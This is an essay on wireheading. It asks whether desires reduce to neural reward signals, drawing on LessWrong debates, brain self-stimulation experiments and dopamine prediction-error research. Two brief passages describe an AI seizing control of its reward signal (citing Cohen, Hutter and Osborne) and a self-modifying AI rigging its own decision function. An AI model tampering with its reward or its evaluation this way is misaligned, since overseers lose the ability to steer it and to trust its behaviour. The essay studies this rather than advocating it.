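# Whether preferences reduce to reward signals in the brain, and whether an agent driven by them can care about the outside world

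## Whether a mind driven by reward signals can want anything else

Animals and some computer programs make choices partly by means of reward signals. A reward signal is activity inside an agent that drives its learning or choices. In a brain, it is the firing of particular cells, including the neurons that release dopamine, and in a program it is a number. A reward is the event that sets off the signal. When a thirsty monkey gets a sip of juice, the juice is the reward and the burst of firing is the reward signal. People often use the word "reward" for both, as do many scientists and philosophers, and this has caused a fair amount of confusion.

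Most people say they want things outside their own heads, such as a cup of tea or a friend's recovery from an illness. Some readers of the neuroscience have concluded that this is a mistake. They argue that reward signals in the brain determine what a person chooses, so the person really wants those signals to occur, and the tea and the friend matter only because they trigger the signals.

If that is right, an agent could take a shortcut called wireheading, which means setting off its reward signal directly, without the events that normally set it off. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* describes an agent with a counter in its head that determines how satisfied it is. If something turns the counter up directly, the agent becomes very satisfied even though nothing it was trying to achieve has happened. The same article traces the term to experiments on rats with electrodes in their brains,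 while Taylor (2012), in *Wireheading*, credits it to Larry Niven's Known Space science fiction stories. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, identifies the original study as Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, in which a rat pressed a bar to send current into the reward centre of its own brain.

### An exchange of June 2011

A short and unusually candid statement of the argument appears in *Natural wireheadings formal request*, a thread on LessWrong, an internet forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. It began when a member asked that any future utopia leave room for plain pleasures such as food, dancing and scratching an itch. Another participant thought this inefficient, since people could have the fun without the activities. That participant's comments are now unsigned, but others in the thread address the writer as muflax.

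Muflax first argued from introspection. Enjoyable activities seemed to break down into a few components, probably fewer than five. Solving a complex problem was worthwhile only because it was one of the few known ways to trigger the enjoyment of learning, and if reading a dictionary had done the same, that would have been fine. Muflax therefore asked why one shouldn't maximise the components directly, writing, "Screw the dungeon, just get the cheese already." Somebody asked muflax to imagine being alone in the universe, having finished a theory of everything, and choosing between two buttons. One would loop thirty seconds of extreme bliss for five minutes, and the other would show five minutes of mildly amusing cat videos. Muflax said the bliss was the obvious choice and could find no deeper reason than that it was the most fun.

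As a self-test, muflax also imagined waking up to learn that their whole life had been a simulation and everyone they had ever known was a chatbot. They thought they would be only slightly disappointed, and took this as weak evidence that they didn't care about anything beyond experience, but allowed that it might just reflect a poor set of relationships.

On 8 June 2011, muflax posted a retraction. After rereading a post on the neuroscience of desire, the writer still could not see how it allowed for caring about external referents, the things outside the head that a person's thoughts stand for. As far as muflax could tell, the brain contained only cells sending signals. "What these neurons optimize is being triggered, not some external state of the world." The writer said this looked like an argument *for* wireheading, but was not confident in it. Unable to reduce preferences in any other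 consistent way, muflax withdrew the endorsement until the matter was clearer. Ten days later, muflax asked the whole forum about it in a post titled "Why No Wireheading?" A participant in the earlier thread had already replied that an optimiser need not optimise only its own inputs.

### The triggering argument

Spelled out, the reasoning in that comment has four steps. Call it the triggering argument.

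1. Choices come about through a comparison of reward signals in the head.
2. An agent wants whatever quantity its choice mechanism selects by.
3. So it wants those signals to go off, and does not want, except as a means, the states of the world that normally set them off.
4. So setting them off directly would serve the agent just as well.

The triggering argument is easy to confuse with hedonism, the old doctrine that people want only pleasure, but the two are different. In *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, the forum member lukeprog attacked hedonism with evidence that "wanting" and "liking" depend on separate though overlapping pathways in the brain. Mice with raised dopamine levels work harder for sweet food than normal mice do, yet show no stronger signs of enjoying it. That is a decent objection to hedonism, but it doesn't affect the triggering argument, because none of that argument's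 four steps mentions pleasure. Two of the post's readers saw the problem. One answered that people might want a dopamine hit as well, in which case a proper pleasure machine would have to stimulate the circuits for wanting, and perhaps those for learning, along with the ones for liking. The other warned that people who give up "maximize pleasure" may just move on to maximising the neural correlates of wanting.

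The first step has scientific support. *The Neuroscience of Desire*, the post that muflax had reread, reports that more than a dozen studies found that two areas of the primate brain, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the striatum, encode the value of different goods and actions on one common scale. This scale lets a shopper compare apples with oranges. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex then rescale the values to exaggerate the differences between the options, and a choice follows.

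Many of the neurons involved behave partly at random, so when two options are close in value, a person sometimes picks the lower one. Researchers also disagreed about whether the brain's several valuation systems feed into one final verdict or can reach inconsistent ones; the post describes the question as unsettled but leans towards a single verdict. Neither point does much damage to the triggering argument, because a choice made by a noisy comparison of signals, or by several conflicting ones, still depends on signals. A more serious limit is that the argument's first step describes only one kind of chooser. As Hibbard points out, artificial agents of other designs select actions with no reward signal at all. If the argument works, it works because of how brains happen to be built, and it shows nothing about choosing in general.

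### Learning by reward, habits and plans

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies how an agent can learn from a reward signal. The agent tries something, receives a number, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever tends to come before high numbers, without being shown the right move. Since a good move may bring reward only much later, many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a situation or plan. They correct this estimate when events turn out better or worse than predicted, and the gap is called the prediction error. According to *The Neuroscience of Desire*, dopamine neurons learn subjective value similarly, by repeated updating after experience.

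The agent may have learned only a habit. For example, a rat might find cheese several times by turning left at a junction. The junction alone then prompts a left turn, because earlier left turns there were rewarded. The habit doesn't represent the cheese. If the rat acts purely from habit, it will keep turning left even after seeing the cheese moved to the right-hand arm, until enough unrewarded trips have lowered its estimate of the value of turning left.

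A rat that plans can do better because it has a world model, an internal representation of how things are and what its actions would do. It can use this model to work out that a right turn now leads to the cheese, even if it has never found food by turning right.

A representation is a state inside an agent that stands for something and can therefore be wrong. For example, a mark on a map still stands for a bridge after a flood has carried the bridge away. The bridge is the mark's external referent. The triggering argument looks rather plausible for an agent that acts purely from habit, because nothing in such an agent could make cheese its goal, rather than left turns or bursts of dopamine. A planner can represent cheese, so it at least has the means to care about it.

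*Do Humans Want Things*, a post from August 2011, doubted whether human brains have the means to value things in the outside world. Neurons register the strength of a stimulus relative to a shifting baseline, so the brain cannot attach value to its objective strength. Suppose a 140-volt electric shock would cure you of a neurological disorder. If your brain could value only stimuli, and never propositions or simulated states of affairs, it could not value a 140-volt shock as such. That seems correct, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that the brain can value only stimuli. A patient who has no idea what 140 volts feels like can read the number on a dial and ask for it. People do this sort of thing constantly, and it is hard to see how they could unless their brains can value a situation that they represent but have never felt.

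Still, an agent can have a world model without caring about the world. A planner may represent its own reward counter as one more object in its surroundings and plan to turn it up. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) describes how a learner might come to do this. The learner's makers send it a large reward signal to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory, and leave it to work out what. The learner may conclude that they were satisfied by the sending of the signal itself, and no observation can refute that. It then has a reason to seize control of the signal, "decoupling the reward from its intended referent".

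Tomasik (2014) is less worried about wireheading. He grants that simple learners that optimise raw input can do it, as can sophisticated agents whose goals concern the world as they believe it to be. But he suspects that many agents will avoid it, either because they are too dumb to know how or because they are smart enough to foresee that it would leave their present goals less satisfied. He calls this speculative. He also assumes that those present goals are about something other than the reward signal, and muflax could not see how they could be.

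### What a desire is made of and what it is for

The earlier comment by muflax treats two different claims as if they were the same: that it was all just neurons firing, and that these neurons optimise being triggered rather than some state of the world. The first claim is about what desires are made of. The second is about what philosophers call the object of a desire, which is what has to be the case for the desire to be fulfilled.

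A desire made of neural activity need not be about neural activity, just as a belief need not be. Someone's belief that it is snowing in Oslo is a pattern of activity in their brain, but it is about Oslo. To find out whether it is true, we have to check the weather there, and even a very good brain scan would not help.

This does not prove that people want anything outside their own heads. Some desires are plainly just for a change in how one feels, as when a person with a migraine wants the pain to stop and would be content if it stopped for any reason. The desire for reward signals could also be for something inside the head. It could even be the only intrinsic desire (a desire for something for its own sake) that anyone has. But someone who believes this has to argue for it, and "it's all neurons" isn't an argument for it, because that would be equally true if people cared only about their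 friends.

Explaining a thing is also different from showing that it doesn't exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this distinction in an essay published on 17 March 2008, in answer to Keats's complaint that philosophy had spoiled the rainbow and emptied the mines of gnomes. *Seq Rerun Explaining vs. Explaining Away* summarizes his reply as saying that the rainbow is still there. Physicists explained rainbows by light and water droplets, which is reduction. Gnomes turned out never to have existed, which is elimination. A reductionist about desire holds that desires exist and are states of the brain, while an eliminativist holds that there are only the signals and that "she wants tea" describes something that doesn't exist.

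In the retraction, muflax called their own model of preferences "eliminativist". But if there are no desires, the triggering argument fails. If nobody wants anything, then nobody wants reward signals, so the third step is false, and triggering the signals directly could not serve anyone's desires. Anyone who recommends wireheading because it would give us what we are really after still assumes that we have desires, but claims that they are for something other than we thought. The position therefore has to be reductionist, with an added claim about what we desire, and only step 2 supports that claim.

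### Wanting what the mechanism selects by

According to step 2, an agent wants whatever quantity its choice mechanism selects by. One difficulty is that you decide to make tea before you drink any, so the decision has to use a forecast rather than a signal from the tea. The mechanism picks the action *a* with the highest *V(a)*, the value that the brain currently assigns to that action. Read literally, then, step 2 implies that you want a high *V(a)*, which you already have before you fill the kettle. To conclude that you want future bursts of dopamine, you have to add that *V(a)* is an estimate of those bursts and of nothing else. That may be true, but it is a claim about what a state in the brain represents, and the selection rule would be the same if *V(a)* were an estimate of how good the tea will be.

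Moral philosophers made a similar point long before anyone recorded from a dopamine neuron. A reader of *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone* quoted a passage on G. E. Moore, who held that a pleasure may already be present in the desire for an object. That pleasure helps move the person to act, but the desire is for the object, and only indirectly for any pleasure that comes from getting it. Applied to reward signals, this view gives a reply to the triggering argument: the signal helps cause the choice, but the person wants the tea.

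The other difficulty, which muflax spotted, appears if you suppose you are an AI that can rewrite itself. Your source code contains a final decision function that takes a list of possible actions with their expected utilities and returns the action with the highest. This function "cares" only about the utility figure, so you could satisfy it by adding a dummy action with the maximum possible score. But muflax wrote that this is not what "I" want, since the part of the program that rates the actions belongs to me too. You could also alter that part to rate every action as perfect, but then you would be looking at the rating from the point of view of the function that picks. The rating function has its own criteria, and circumventing them would be wrong.

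Even then, muflax leaned towards the picking function, because what it optimises is much easier to state and always consistent, whereas people are hypocrites whose choices often match neither what they profess nor what they find by introspection. That makes the simplest component of a mind a convenient choice, but nothing about it shows that its "wants" are the ones that count. Once the rating function counts as part of the agent, its criteria may well be about tea and sick friends, and then the third step no longer follows.

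## Rats and patients who could stimulate their own brains

According to the fourth step of the triggering argument, setting off an agent's reward signals directly would serve it just as well as the events that normally set them off. The best available evidence for this comes from experiments, begun in the 1950s, in which scientists gave animals and a few people a button that let them set off these signals themselves. Many pressed it for hours, and some rats gave up food and water to do so.

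### A misplaced electrode

Late in 1953, in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University, James Olds put a rat with a wire in its brain into an open box. Whenever the rat approached one corner, he pressed a button that sent a small current down the wire. The rat kept coming back to that corner. Olds had more or less expected it to stay away, as other researchers' animals had done, according to *Brain Centers and Positive Reinforcement*, a University of Michigan review from the 1960s.

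HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces Olds's 1956 account. At first he and his colleagues attributed the behaviour to curiosity. By the second day they could steer the rat to almost any spot by giving it a pulse of current for each step in the right direction. They then kept food from it for 24 hours and put it on a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms. The rat received current halfway down the right arm. It learned to go there, and stopped there every time without reaching the food.

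The electrode had missed its target, a part of the midbrain that controls sleep, and Olds believed it had instead hit a nerve pathway connected with smell. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, adds that nobody recovered the rat's brain for examination, so the exact site remains uncertain.

*Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) reported an experiment in which rats controlled the current. NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954* describes the design. Each press of a large lever sent a brief pulse to the electrode. The current was available for three hours and then off for thirty minutes, and the experimenters recorded the share of 30-second intervals in which the rat pressed at least once. If a rat pressed more with the current on, they counted the site as rewarding. At some sites the rats avoided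 the lever, and at others the current made no difference. The most effective sites were in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. Olds and Milner described the control that stimulation there had over behaviour as extreme, "possibly exceeding that exercised by any other reward previously used in animal experimentation".

The first rat that Olds tested with a lever pressed it about once every five seconds. When he turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

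Later rats pressed much faster. In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) used a pedal that rats would step on anyway when they looked out of the box's only opening. Without current, they stepped on it about 25 times in the first hour and five times an hour or less after that. With current, they stepped on it about 200 times an hour when the electrode was at the front of the forebrain, often around 5,000 times when it was in the rear of the hypothalamus (a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger and thirst), and as many as 7,000 times when it was in part of the midbrain.

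### Was it only a compulsion to press?

Olds worried that the current might just be setting off some compulsive movement in rats shut in a small box, rather than being something they sought. He therefore made hungry rats run a maze to reach the pedal. On their first run of the day, they averaged over 100 seconds on the first day, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three. They had not yet received any current on those days, so it could not have been driving them through the maze, and they were instead going where they had learned to get it.

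He also made rats cross an electrified grid to get from one stimulation lever to another. Well-fed rats endured far more painful foot shocks for brain stimulation than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured for a meal.

The popular story that the rat presses until it collapses is roughly right for electrodes in the hypothalamus. One such rat stimulated itself more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and started again at the same rate. But a rat with an electrode in the septal area, where Olds and Milner had found their most striking effects, could have enough. It pressed 1,000 times when given one hour a day, and still only about 1,000 times when given the whole day.

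Some evidence also suggests that rats do not simply want the strongest stimulation they can get. Stein and Ray (1959) gave rats two levers, both of which delivered a pulse. One lever also raised the current slightly for the next pulse, while the other lowered it. Two rats tested for four and six hours switched between the levers and kept the current within a fairly narrow range. They may have been avoiding something unpleasant rather than keeping the reward signal at the level they wanted. A stronger current spreads further from the electrode, and Olds had found that in the middle of the hypothalamus it can reach areas whose stimulation rats dislike.

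### Choosing the current over food and water

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, reported that hungry rats would neglect food for brain stimulation, which researchers came to call self-starvation. One explanation was that the stimulation stopped the rats from feeling hungry. If so, they neglected the food because they no longer wanted it, rather than because they wanted the stimulation more.

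Rossi and Stutz (1978), in *The self-deprivation phenomenon*, tested this on sixteen rats. They gave the rats only half an hour a day to get water, and during that time the rats could choose between a lever for water and a lever for brain stimulation. Eight rats almost completely neglected the water, and the other eight kept drinking. When Rossi and Stutz repeated the test with food, the eight rats that had neglected water neglected food too.

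The experimenters had recorded exactly when each rat stimulated itself during the choice sessions. They then disconnected the stimulation lever and played the recorded pattern back into the rat's brain while it had access to water or food alone. The rats pressed for water and food about as much as they normally did, so the current had not removed their thirst or hunger, even though they worked for it instead of drinking when they had to press a lever to get it.

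The eight rats that deprived themselves are good evidence that an animal can choose direct stimulation over things it needs. But the playback result is a problem for the triggering argument. If a thirsty rat wants water only as a way to set off reward signals, a free supply of those signals should make water less urgent, and it did not. A defender can answer that the rat wants as many signals as possible and that drinking adds more. That could be true, but it fits poorly with the septal rats that had enough after 1,000 presses.

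An electrode excites whatever is near its tip, so these studies could not show that dopamine neurons were responsible. With optogenetics, researchers can now give one type of cell a light-sensitive protein and switch on only those cells through an optical fibre. In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Vincent Pascoli and colleagues let mice press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons with light. The mice did so eagerly. When the experimenters added electric shocks to the feet, about 60 per cent carried on and the rest mostly gave up. Dopamine activity alone is therefore enough to produce determined pursuit and, in some mice, compulsion.

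### What the patients did and felt

A rat cannot explain why it presses. People can, so the few human cases carry a lot of weight, probably more than they deserve.

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, implanted electrodes in patients with severe psychiatric and neurological illnesses. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, Heath (1963) described two who could stimulate themselves by pressing buttons, and concluded that patients will do so at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. One, a man with narcolepsy, preferred a button connected to his septal area. He said that it made him feel good, as if he were building up to an orgasm, but that he could never get there, which was why he sometimes pressed frantically. The other, a man with epilepsy, most often pressed a button that made him irritable. He said he kept pressing it because it brought him close to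 recovering a memory that he could not quite grasp.

This second man was pressing to get at a memory, but if we had only a count of his presses, we would probably have said that he had found his pleasure centre.

Heath's most notorious patient was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, whom Charles Moan and Heath described in 1972. He pressed his button as many as 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested when the staff disconnected him. Moan and Heath wrote that he felt overwhelming euphoria. The published reports describe sexual arousal and a strong urge to press again, but Kent Berridge, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, has pointed out that they do not quote B-19 as plainly saying that the stimulation felt nice.

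The treatment was meant to make B-19, who was gay, heterosexual, so the researchers arranged for him to have sex with a female prostitute in the laboratory. This was ethically appalling and nearly as bad scientifically. Heath was treating very ill people who depended on him and could guess what he hoped to hear. He reported on them one or two at a time, without the comparisons needed to separate the effects of the current from those of expectation. Other early reports also gave little detail. The Michigan review mentions "extreme euphoria" from electrodes in one set of pathways and feelings of "well being" from another, but notes that accounts of what patients felt had not been extensive.

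The best-documented human case is more recent and came about by accident. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She had suffered from chronic pain for more than a decade (io9, *The Curious Case of a Woman Addicted to Her Brain Implant*). The stimulation gave her erotic sensations, and she began to use it compulsively.

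Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) reproduces the passage describing what happened to the patient next. At the worst point, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to increase the current. She had anxiety attacks and became almost completely inactive. Several times she begged for someone to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

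Portenoy and colleagues concluded that people can become addicted to deep brain stimulation, and the case supports that. But it does not support the claim that stimulation served the patient as well as the rest of her life had. If she wanted only reward signals, it is hard to see why she would ask anyone to take away the best source of them she had ever had. Perhaps she wanted to escape the anxiety. That would still be a desire about her own feelings, but not a desire for the signals the dial was giving her.

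### Wanting something without liking it

To explain how someone could pursue a thing so hard and get so little from it, Berridge and his colleague Terry Robinson distinguish "liking", the pleasure something gives, from "wanting", the pull it exerts on attention and effort. The two usually occur together, but experiments can change one without the other.

Liking is hard to measure in rats, so Berridge and Robinson observed their facial reactions. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar and gape when they taste something bitter, and human babies react similarly. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in parts of rats' brains, the rats stopped eating and would have starved without artificial feeding. Yet they licked their lips as much as before when sugar solution ran into their mouths. Apparently they still liked food but no longer wanted it. In other experiments, Berridge's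 group injected opioid drugs into small areas of rats' brains, which made the rats lick their lips more for the same sugar.

The mice with raised dopamine mentioned earlier show the opposite change, since they want rewards more but don't like them more. Yvain, a writer on LessWrong, applies this distinction to self-stimulation in *Are wireheads happy?*, arguing that you could go to great lengths to find a surgeon willing to implant the electrode and end up with an overwhelming urge to keep the current on but no happiness.

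Electrode studies provide some direct evidence for this. *Identical "feeding" and "rewarding" systems in the lateral hypothalamus of rats* (1962) reported that every rat which ate when its hypothalamus received current would also stimulate itself at a high rate through the same electrode. This is puzzling if the current makes a rat hungry, because hunger is not something a rat would be expected to seek out. One possibility is that the current makes food taste delicious. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested this by giving rats sugar solution with the current on. The current made the rats eat without making the food any nicer, since they licked their lips no more than usual and, if anything, showed more signs of dislike.

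These experiments measure a facial reaction to something in the mouth, so they do not establish how the current itself feels to a rat. It may well feel good at some sites. But the experiments show that eager pursuit is poor evidence of pleasure.

Berridge and Robinson use the term incentive salience for what dopamine adds to a sight, sound or object when it becomes "wanted". This differs from everyday wanting. A smoker who has sincerely decided to quit can find that a packet on the table still catches her attention and tempts her. In their theory of addiction, first published in 1993, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems lastingly oversensitive, so that they "want" drugs and anything associated with them more and more, while the pleasure stays the same or fades. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (2025), Robinson and Berridge compared the theory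 with its rivals, including the view that addiction is an extreme habit, and argued that it still explains important features of addiction. They also considered extending it to gambling, which involves no drug.

A defender of the triggering argument might welcome these findings, since they suggest that dopamine can drive behaviour without pleasure. But the objects to which the "wanting" attaches are a problem for the defender.

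### What the animal at the lever wants

In *Optogenetic excitation of central amygdala amplifies and narrows incentive motivation to pursue one reward above another* (2014), Mike Robinson, Shelley Warlow and Berridge gave rats two ways to earn identical sugar. One also switched on a light that activated neurons in the central amygdala, a small region involved in emotion and motivation. The rats came to pursue the sugar paired with the light and ignored the other. The stimulation had made that sugar intensely attractive but had little attraction of its own, since the rats would not work for the light without sugar.

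Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge later paired the same kind of stimulation with a metal rod that gave the rats an electric shock. Some rats kept going back to touch the rod. The stimulation had made a harmful object attractive, since the rats were very unlikely to have wanted shocks all along or to have found them pleasant.

One should not generalize this to every electrode. Mice will work to activate their dopamine neurons with no food on offer, and Olds's rats ran a maze for current alone, so something about the stimulation attracted them. But it need not have been the reward signal. A rat presumably doesn't know that it has neurons, so if it wants them to fire, it can only want this under some other description, such as "that feeling again". A sensation is then the more natural candidate for what it wants. The woman with the thalamic electrode plainly had sensations to pursue.

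For some animals, the stimulation may resemble food. Rolls, Burton and Mora (1980), in *Neurophysiological analysis of brain stimulation reward*, found that at some sites in monkeys, self-stimulation activates neurons that also respond to the sight or taste of food. In the 1962 experiment on feeding, rats often stimulated themselves much more when they were hungry. Perhaps a hungry rat at the lever wants food and mistakes the stimulation for it, as a thirsty traveller who wants water might walk towards a mirage. The rat's eagerness would then not show that it wants the stimulation itself.

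The triggering argument also depends on the claim that, before anyone implanted an electrode, the rat already wanted its reward signals and cared about food only as a way to get them. Olds's rats first stepped on the pedal by accident, while looking out of the box, and began to search for more stimulation only afterward. Since reward signals drive learning, each pulse may have changed what the rat valued, so its later pressing doesn't show what it wanted before. Similarly, if someone tries heroin and then wants little else, that doesn't show he had only ever loved his children as a substitute for heroin.

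A defender can reply that first exposure sometimes reveals an old desire. A child who tastes chocolate and demands more probably already liked sweet things. It is hard to tell from behavior after exposure whether the stimulation revealed a desire or created one. It would help to know what an agent chooses when it understands what the stimulation would do but has not yet had any, and what the reward signals do in an animal that receives no stimulation, where they have to respond to juice and food.

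## Monkeys, fruit juice and what dopamine neurons signal

The neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz spent years using electrodes to record from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys working for food or juice. His results bear on the first step of the triggering argument, that choices result from comparing reward signals in the head. Dopamine neurons do carry a reward signal, but it doesn't simply mark the arrival of something good, which makes it an odd candidate for what a monkey wants.

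Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, combined the recordings with a theory of learning from computer science. In one task, when a small light came on, a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice. At first, most of its dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, the monkey reached for the lever as soon as the light came on. By then the neurons fired at the light and no longer responded to the juice.

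When a trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, its dopamine neurons fired well below their usual rate at exactly the moment the juice should have come, more than a second after the light. Nothing else happened at that moment, so the monkey's brain must have kept track of when the juice was due.

The neurons fired for a morsel of apple much as they did for juice, but a puff of air on the hand or a drop of salt water in the mouth produced no such burst. A later review, *Behavioral Theories and the Neurophysiology of Reward* (Schultz, 2006), reports that when experimenters delivered the juice early, the neurons fired at once and their firing did not dip at the usual time. When the juice came late, their firing dipped at the usual time and they fired when it arrived.

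A procedure called blocking shows that the neurons come to respond to a picture that precedes juice only if the monkey was not already expecting the juice. A monkey first learns that one picture predicts juice. The experimenters then show a second picture along with it and give the same juice as before. The neurons do not come to respond to the second picture, even though it precedes juice every time, because the monkey already expected the juice from the first. The same neurons do come to respond to a new picture if it precedes juice that the monkey did not expect.

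### The prediction error

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had developed a way for programs to learn predictions in the early 1980s, and it uses a quantity that changes just as the firing does. This is the prediction error:

δ = *r* + γ*V*(next) − *V*(now)

Here δ is the error and *r* is a number representing the reward the agent has just received. *V*(now) is the total future reward the agent predicted from the situation it was in, and *V*(next) is the total it predicts from the situation it has just moved into. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. After each step, the agent corrects *V*(now) by adding a fraction of the error, set by the learning rate.

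Suppose a drop of juice gives a reward of 1, γ is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. A light always comes on before the juice, but the agent has no cue that the light is coming, so it predicts no reward until the light appears. On the first trial, the value of the light is 0, so the error at the light is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the agent raises the value of the light by half of this, to 0.5. On the second trial, the error at the light is 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, because the agent has gone from expecting no reward to expecting 0.5. The error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5.

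| Trial | Error at the light | Error at the juice | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |

With more trials, the error at the juice approaches 0 and the error at the light approaches 1, which matches the burst's move from the juice to the light. If the juice doesn't come on the fourth trial, the error is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, which corresponds to the dip. Nothing predicts the light, so the error there doesn't fade. If a bell always rang before the light, the error would move to the bell.

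The example treats the wait between light and juice as a single step, so it can't explain why the dip comes at the right moment. To get the timing right, Schultz and colleagues had their model represent the light separately at each moment after it came on. They admitted that almost nothing was known about how the brain does this, and their critics have since focused on that part of the theory.

The equation otherwise fits the recordings very well. *Updating dopamine reward signals*, a 2013 review, describes a multi-step task in which the firing closely followed the errors calculated from the sum of several future rewards. *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, from 2017, lists two dozen studies in support of the prediction-error account.

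### What an agent that wanted prediction errors would do

If dopamine signals prediction errors, and the monkey really wants its dopamine neurons to fire, then it wants prediction errors. A fully predicted drop of juice produces no error, so an agent that wanted errors would seek pleasant surprises rather than juice.

An agent that wanted positive prediction errors would also have a reason to avoid learning what to expect. Once its predictions are accurate, its errors average zero, however much juice it gets. To keep them positive, it would have to keep expecting too little. A person like this would be better off forgetting every evening that breakfast was coming, and would prefer not to know the date of payday. People do sometimes like surprises, but hardly anyone tries to stay ignorant of every good thing that is coming.

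The trained monkey kept reaching for the lever even though the juice no longer produced a burst of dopamine activity. This is only weak evidence against the triggering argument, because a defender can say the monkey reached for the lever to avoid the dip in activity that occurs when expected juice doesn't arrive.

A more serious complication is that Schultz and colleagues suggested an animal could use the signal to choose actions as well as to learn, taking those that go with raised dopamine and avoiding those that go with lowered dopamine. They simulated a simple creature in an arena with coloured blocks, where blue blocks held the most reward and red blocks the least. When the creature looked from a poor spot towards a better one, its prediction error went up, and it could use this to decide where to go.

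This agent makes the same choices as one that pursues reward, even though it sounds like one that pursues errors. Suppose it predicts 0.5 from where it stands and can move to a spot worth 0.8 or one worth 0.6. With γ at 1 and no reward on the way, the errors would be 0.3 and 0.1, so it goes to the spot worth 0.8. The value of its present position is subtracted from both options, so it never changes which one ranks higher. The two kinds of agent would behave differently only if they could alter their own expectations, because only the one that wanted errors would have a reason to lower them.

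In a children's game, one child looks for a hidden sweet while the others call out "warmer" or "colder". The calls guide her, but she wants the sweet. If she only wanted to hear "warmer", she could keep stepping away from the sweet and back towards it.

The comparison supports the triggering argument even less when it comes to learning. An error changes the value that the agent gives to the light, which affects what it does on later trials. Schultz calls the dopamine response an ideal teaching signal, but an animal can learn what to choose from a signal without choosing the signal itself. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) treats learning, choice and pleasure as separate though closely connected functions of reward, and describes desire as an active process that directs behaviour towards identifiable goals.

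The dopamine signal is also too crude to explain choice by itself. The neurons fire in the same way for apple and for juice, so an animal relying on this signal alone might learn to approach food when it was thirsty, as Schultz and colleagues point out. Other parts of the brain must distinguish between rewards. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, researchers recorded a neuron that responded to a cue for grenadine juice but not to one for apple juice, wherever the cue appeared.

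So something in a monkey's brain does distinguish one juice from another, but this doesn't show what the monkey wants. Schultz asks whether an apple is rewarding because of its sight, its taste, the swallowing or the later rise in blood sugar. Animals work for saccharin, which has no nutritional value, and this suggests that taste is sometimes enough. A monkey that wanted only tastes would want nothing outside its own head, but it still wouldn't be wanting bursts of dopamine, which are different from tastes and from the sensations an electrode produces.

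### Rival accounts of dopamine

These objections to the idea of wanting dopamine depend on the theory that dopamine signals errors in predicting reward. Some neuroscientists think the theory is wrong, and others think it is incomplete.

The most direct challenge comes from Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They propose that animals learn mainly by looking back. When something important happens, such as the arrival of sugar, the animal works out what came before it more often than expected by chance. It can then use Bayes' rule to predict how often sugar will follow a light from how often the light has preceded sugar. In their view, dopamine signals that the cause of the current event is worth learning.

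This theory accounts for many of the classic findings, including blocking, so Jeong and colleagues devised eleven tests for which the two theories predict different results. In the simplest one, they gave mice drops of sugar water at random times, about twelve seconds apart on average, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum. These mice had never taken part in an experiment, so the first few drops should have surprised them most. If dopamine signals prediction errors, the response should have shrunk a little as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice had licked eagerly from the first drop, so they probably weren't just learning to value sugar.

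In another test, the mice learned that sugar came three seconds after a sound, and the experimenters then permanently lengthened the delay to nine seconds. If the prediction-error theory were right, the dopamine response to the sound should have weakened, and dopamine should have dipped three seconds after the sound, when no sugar came. Neither happened, though the mice quickly adjusted their licking to the new delay. When the experimenters stopped giving sugar altogether, the mice stopped licking in response to the sound long before the sound stopped triggering dopamine.

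These results fit the standard theory poorly, but the problem may lie mainly in how the theory treats time. A defender can keep the prediction error and change how the model divides up the wait for a reward.

Qian and colleagues defended forward prediction with an experiment. After animals had learned that a cue predicted a reward, the researchers gave them extra rewards without that cue. These weakened the original association more when no cue preceded them than when a different cue did. If animals only look back from each reward to see whether the original cue came first, this difference is hard to explain, because the original cue preceded neither kind of extra reward.

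*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, published in January 2026, calls their conclusion premature. Animals may treat two cues for the same reward as much the same. An extra reward with its own cue would then fit the rule that a cue comes before a reward, but one without a cue would break it. This defence of the backward-looking theory works only if the animals did generalise from one cue to the other.

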